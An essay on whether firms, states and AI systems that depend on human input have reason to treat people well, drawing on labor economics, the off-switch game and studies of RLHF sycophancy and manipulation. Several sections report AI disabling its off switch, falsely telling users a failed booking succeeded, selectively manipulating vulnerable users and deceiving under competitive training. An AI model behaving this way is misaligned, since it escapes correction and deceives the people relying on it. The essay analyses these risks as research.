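Even if people would accept $4, the employer does better to pay $6, because that wage gives the lowest cost per unit of work. In general, the employer should raise the wage until a further 1 percent raise brings only 1 percent more work. Bliss and Stern (1978), in the first part of *Productivity, wages and nutrition*, derive this rule for an employer who wants to get a given output with the smallest wage bill.

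A worker paid $10 a day might be able to see a dentist and keep her children in school, but her employer would pay a third more for each unit of work. As in the spending model, she gets a minimum that does not rise with the employer's wealth.

Yellen gives four reasons why good pay might also be profitable in rich countries. Well-paid workers have more to lose if their employer catches them shirking, and they quit less often. Higher wages attract more capable applicants, and workers may respond to generous treatment with extra effort.

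In the shirking model, unemployment makes the threat of dismissal effective. If every employer paid the same high wage and jobs were plentiful, a dismissed worker could easily find another job, so the threat would mean little. Unemployment benefits also weaken it. An employer can therefore have reason both to pay its own workers well and to want other people to be badly off.

In some industries pay has little effect on productivity, and employers there pay only what it takes to fill the job. Much annotation work seems to be like this.

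Hungry people can do less no matter who employs them, so the argument applies to firms, states and AI systems. These may differ in how far ahead they plan. A firm that keeps its workers for six months gains little by preventing an illness that would appear in ten years, while a state that expects to tax them for 40 years gains much more.

### Force instead of care

An optimizer that needs people's work can also get it by threatening them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, point out that most labor arrangements in history have relied on force, and ask when employers choose it. Their model has four steps.

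1. The employer spends money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal worse, such as guards, friendly courts or the confiscation of identity papers.
2. It offers the worker a reward if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. She accepts if this is at least as good as refusing. Refusing gives her whatever she could get elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to her.
4. She chooses how hard to work, which determines the chance of success.

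A threat that makes refusal a dollar worse for a worker lets the employer cut her reward for success by a dollar. If she succeeds on half of all days, this saves the employer 50 cents a day on average. If she works harder and succeeds on nine days in ten, it saves 90 cents. Employers who want more effort therefore spend more on threats.

More productive employers therefore use more force, and workers are worse off with them. In a free labor market, workers are usually better off with a more productive employer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite evidence that forced laborers often receive nearly as much income as comparable free workers, so pay alone is a poor guide to how an employer treats people.

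Scarcity does not reliably protect workers either. Some historians think serfdom declined in Western Europe because plague had made labor scarce. But in Eastern Europe, forced labor increased as the population fell. In the model, scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages force, but it can also improve their alternatives, which discourages it. Force increases if the price rises by more than the alternatives improve.

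This is worrying if AI takes over most other work. People's alternatives would get worse, and the few inputs only they could supply might become more valuable. In the model, both changes lead to more force.

The best reply is that force works badly for jobs that require care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coercion to be rare in jobs that need skills useful mainly to one employer, because workers avoid learning skills that make them more worth coercing. A frightened rater could also give careless answers without anyone noticing.

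Still, states have forced experts to do difficult work. In the late 1930s the Soviet Union imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and many of his colleagues and had them design a bomber in custody. The authorities could test the airplane, but they would have had more trouble finding out what the prisoners thought of the government, because frightened people report whatever opinion seems safest. Force therefore works better for getting expert work that someone can check than for getting honest reports of what people want.

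An optimizer that needs human input is more likely to treat people well when they can refuse and go elsewhere. Some optimizers can use force to prevent this much more easily than others. Functioning courts deter firms from using force. A state may control the courts and the police, and cheap AI surveillance would make it easier to stop people from leaving. An AI pursuing its own objective would be restrained only by those who could still stop it.

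### How many people the optimizer would need

Suppose an optimizer looks after everyone who supplies it with input. If about 6 percent of workers maintain AI systems, as forecast, that would be roughly 215 million people out of a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. Including their families, at the world average number of people per worker, brings the total to about 500 million, or 6 percent of everyone alive. The optimizer's need for human input would give it no reason to look after the other 94 percent.

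An optimizer that needed human preferences only as data might be able to get them from a small population, because a sample of about a thousand people is enough to measure an opinion.

Rare talent gives an optimizer a better reason to want a large population. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 million about 5.2. The difference is real but small for a population a thousand times as large. An optimizer looking for talent would also have to educate children before it knew which of them were talented, as states do now.

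The people an optimizer needed might also insist that it protect everyone else. Doctors who graded medical answers could refuse to work unless the optimizer paid for hospitals that treated the public. But each doctor would have a reason to accept a private deal, as the radiologists did when a developer wanted their labels.

A firm's interest in people is narrow, because it needs only its own suppliers and customers. A state that depends on taxes and soldiers needs much of its population, but that need weakens as machines replace workers and soldiers. An AI might need only a sample of people, or none.

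### A veto as information

Human judgment can also be useful because people know things that an AI does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers an AI whose goal is to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act on its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −8 to her, with equal odds, and she knows which.

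- If the AI acts at once, the result is worth 1 on average.
- If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0.
- If it waits, she allows the plan only when it is good, so the result is worth 5 on average.

Her veto is therefore worth 4, the difference between waiting and the next best choice. This value falls as the AI becomes more certain. If it is 99 percent sure that the plan is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.90, so the veto is worth only 0.08.

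She may also make mistakes. With equal odds, consulting her is worthwhile as long as she is wrong less than 44 percent of the time. At 99 percent confidence, she must be wrong in fewer than about 1 in 125 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

When the AI's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, they prove that its incentive to wait is

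Δ = σ²k − |μ|c

Here μ is the AI's best estimate of the plan's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. The term k measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the plan's real value, and c is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI does better by waiting when it is uncertain and she is a good judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that an AI dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

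Designers cannot solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with too little confidence becomes less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of options it has.

The game assumes that the AI's goal is a person's good, so it does not explain why an AI would care about people. An AI with a different goal would gain nothing by learning that the person disliked its plan, and her veto would only get in the way. A firm falls between these two cases. It wants to know when customers dislike a product because they may stop buying it, but it has less use for complaints from people who live downwind of its factory.

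### After the AI has learned

Even an AI whose goal is to serve people might eventually stop needing their judgment. This objection, called *fully updated deference*, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which favors AI systems that are uncertain about human preferences.

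An AI that can learn what people want by observing them will eventually know as much as it can and have no reason to defer. It may even resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and then act. In the example with equal odds, suppose the AI could disable the switch and find out the plan's value for itself, but would lose 1 unit of value by doing so. That option is worth 4. Waiting for a person who never makes a mistake is worth 5, but if she is wrong a fifth of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2 and the AI does best to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other sources of information, which could create this incentive.

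If the AI has learned correctly, this may do little harm, because it would keep doing what people want. The danger is that its designers may have given it the wrong thing to learn. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It needs people only until it knows the color, and their objections to paperclips aren't evidence about which color they prefer.

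One reply is that people's preferences keep changing, so the AI's uncertainty returns. Suppose the AI is 99 percent sure that a person wants the plan, but her preference has a 5 percent chance of reversing each year. If the AI doesn't check, its confidence falls to 94 percent after one year and 79 percent after five. The value of her veto rises from 0.08 to 0.47, then to 1.69.

This seems right for an AI that tries to satisfy whatever people want at the time, but less helpful for any other AI. An AI that aimed only to satisfy the wishes people had in 2026 could ignore later changes. Even an AI that tried to satisfy current wishes might keep up with them by watching a small sample of people, without letting anyone overrule it. It could also influence people's preferences to make them more stable or easier to satisfy.

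### Winning approval without earning it

A system that needs good ratings can get them by doing good work, but also by flattering or misleading its raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how ordinary preference training can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 62 percent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward for agreeing is then about half a point higher. Suppose also that the model agreed with such users 20 percent of the time before training. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.5, the model will agree 40 percent of the time after training. If the weight is 0.1, it will agree 97 percent of the time.

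Shapira and colleagues found that gaps of this kind were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup they tried. They propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from making the problem worse.

Real raters may be less biased than this example assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices. In one collection, gathered by Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time when one answer was more agreeable than the other. Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, visitors to a public website for comparing models tended to favor agreement, while annotators recruited in five countries slightly favored correction. Developers can evidently reduce the bias by choosing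 who rates the answers and how.

The same Meta researchers found a larger effect after training. When they put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about 7 percentage points. Information that helps an assistant serve a user can also lead it to agree with her when it shouldn't.

Models can learn worse behavior than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on feedback from simulated users. One task was to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

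Williams and colleagues trained a model in simulated therapy sessions where only some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users were 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. The change often did not show up on standard safety tests. Extra safety training improved the model's scores on those tests but removed little of the harmful behavior. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users reacted, the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior but not how often it would with real people.

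Competition can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing. A 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, even though they had told the models to be truthful.

A mild version of this happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. ChatGPT began to praise users excessively. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had looked good in a small trial with users, and OpenAI released it despite expert testers' doubts.

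OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A firm that wants to keep its customers has more reason to correct flattery they notice and dislike than flattery they enjoy.

People do not always notice when a model misleads them. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs, and telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced that effect.

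### How much AI can change people's minds

An optimizer that could change people's beliefs at will would never have to satisfy those people. AI can persuade people who agree to a debate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it could supply more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

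Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but people can decline to have one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence outside experiments that AI is changing people's minds on a large scale.

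These results are reassuring about politics, at least for now, but less so about ratings. A system can get a good rating without changing anyone's deeper beliefs, and the booking assistant only had to hide an error to get one.

A firm may pursue engagement, a government may pursue approval in the polls, and an AI may pursue the reward from its training. All three need people to respond in a certain way, which is different from needing them to be well. People are safer when they can see the results of an optimizer's actions for themselves and live with them for a while before responding.

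### Trade and curiosity

Some economists would expect AI to trade with people even if it became better than them at everything. By the principle of *comparative advantage*, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at every task, as long as they differ in what they give up to do each one. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because typing would take time away from surgery.

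Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They reply that trade does not guarantee people a living. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

The principle also assumes that each party keeps what it owns. Suppose a person's daily work is worth $3 to an AI, while the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth $40 a day to it. The AI would gain more by trading with her than by ignoring her, but it would gain the most by taking her land and energy.

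The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs might respect human property because the same rules would protect them from one another. That is possible, but AIs could also agree on rules that protect only AIs, as European settlers enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

Trade protects people best from a firm, because a state can stop the firm from taking what it wants. It protects them less from a state or an AI that no higher authority can stop.

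Curiosity is another proposed reason. In 2023 Elon Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would probably want to keep humanity because people are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that living, free people are unlikely to be the best way to satisfy whatever interests an AI has. The AI might prefer to study something else, or to make new creatures that suit its interests better, as people bred dogs from wolves.

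Even an AI that was interested in people would not necessarily treat them well. Biologists, for example, find mice fascinating but keep millions of them in cages. An AI might also learn most of what it wanted to know from records and a small captive population of people, and it might find suffering as interesting as happiness.

### Dependence created by law

Law can make people necessary even when machines could do the work. Consent laws let people withhold their data, and other laws require a human to make certain decisions. Since 2025, for example, California has required that a doctor or other qualified professional make any insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have important decisions about them made entirely by machine.

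Consent laws spread this leverage more widely than laws requiring human review, since nearly everyone has data but few people are qualified to review an insurance claim. Neither kind of law ensures people's well-being. Someone short of money may consent for a few dollars, and a reviewer may approve decisions without reading them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 payment denials, an account the company disputed. A law like California's would give an insurer a reason to employ such doctors, but not necessarily to allow them enough time to consider each claim.

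Complying with these laws also takes up a larger share of costs as machines improve. Suppose the law requires a $50 human review of work that an AI does for $500. The review is 9 percent of the total cost. If the AI's price falls to $5, the review is 91 percent. Firms then have much more to gain from repeal, and customers can see what the law costs them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also note that existing rules favor AI, because employers have to pay payroll taxes and meet minimum-wage and safety standards only for people.

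Laws that preserve unnecessary jobs can last a long time. New Jersey has required attendants to pump gas since 1949, although drivers in other states do it themselves. Oregon had a similar law for about 70 years before largely abandoning it in 2023. Both laws affected a minor everyday expense. A rule that slowed a whole economy, or an army, would face far more pressure for repeal, especially if rival countries had no such rule.

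A law also needs someone to enforce it. A firm obeys because it can be fined or taken to court. A government obeys its constitution if judges, officials and voters can force it to. An AI would obey if people could still shut it down, or if it valued obeying the law. Legal dependence therefore requires some other source of power, though it can make that power last longer. For example, a law that gave millions of people a necessary role would give them a reason to vote to keep it.

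### Valuing people as a means and for themselves

A dairy farmer who cares only about money looks after a cow while she gives enough milk to pay for her feed. The farmer values the cow as a means to something else, which philosophers call *instrumental value*. Someone who loves an old guard dog keeps paying the vet after it has gone deaf, because they value the dog for itself. Philosophers call this *final value*. Both kinds of value can lead to the same care for years, until the animal stops being useful.

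An AI can value a person both as an end and as a means. The one in the off-switch game values a person's good for its own sake and her judgment as a way to serve that good. If it learned to predict her perfectly, it would stop consulting her but keep trying to help her.

Even if an AI valued people only slightly for their own sake, that might matter a great deal if the AI had vast resources. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving people their share. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replies that the same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that a billionaire does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. The small size of the sacrifice helps people only if the AI cares enough to make it, and cares about something close enough to what people want for themselves.

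Needing people does not make an optimizer care about them for their own sake if it doesn't already, but it can give a firm a reason to build an AI that does. A developer that needs customers' trust may try to train an AI to care about them even when no one is checking, because customers would be right to distrust one that only pretended to. If the training worked, the AI would still care about those people after the developer stopped needing them.
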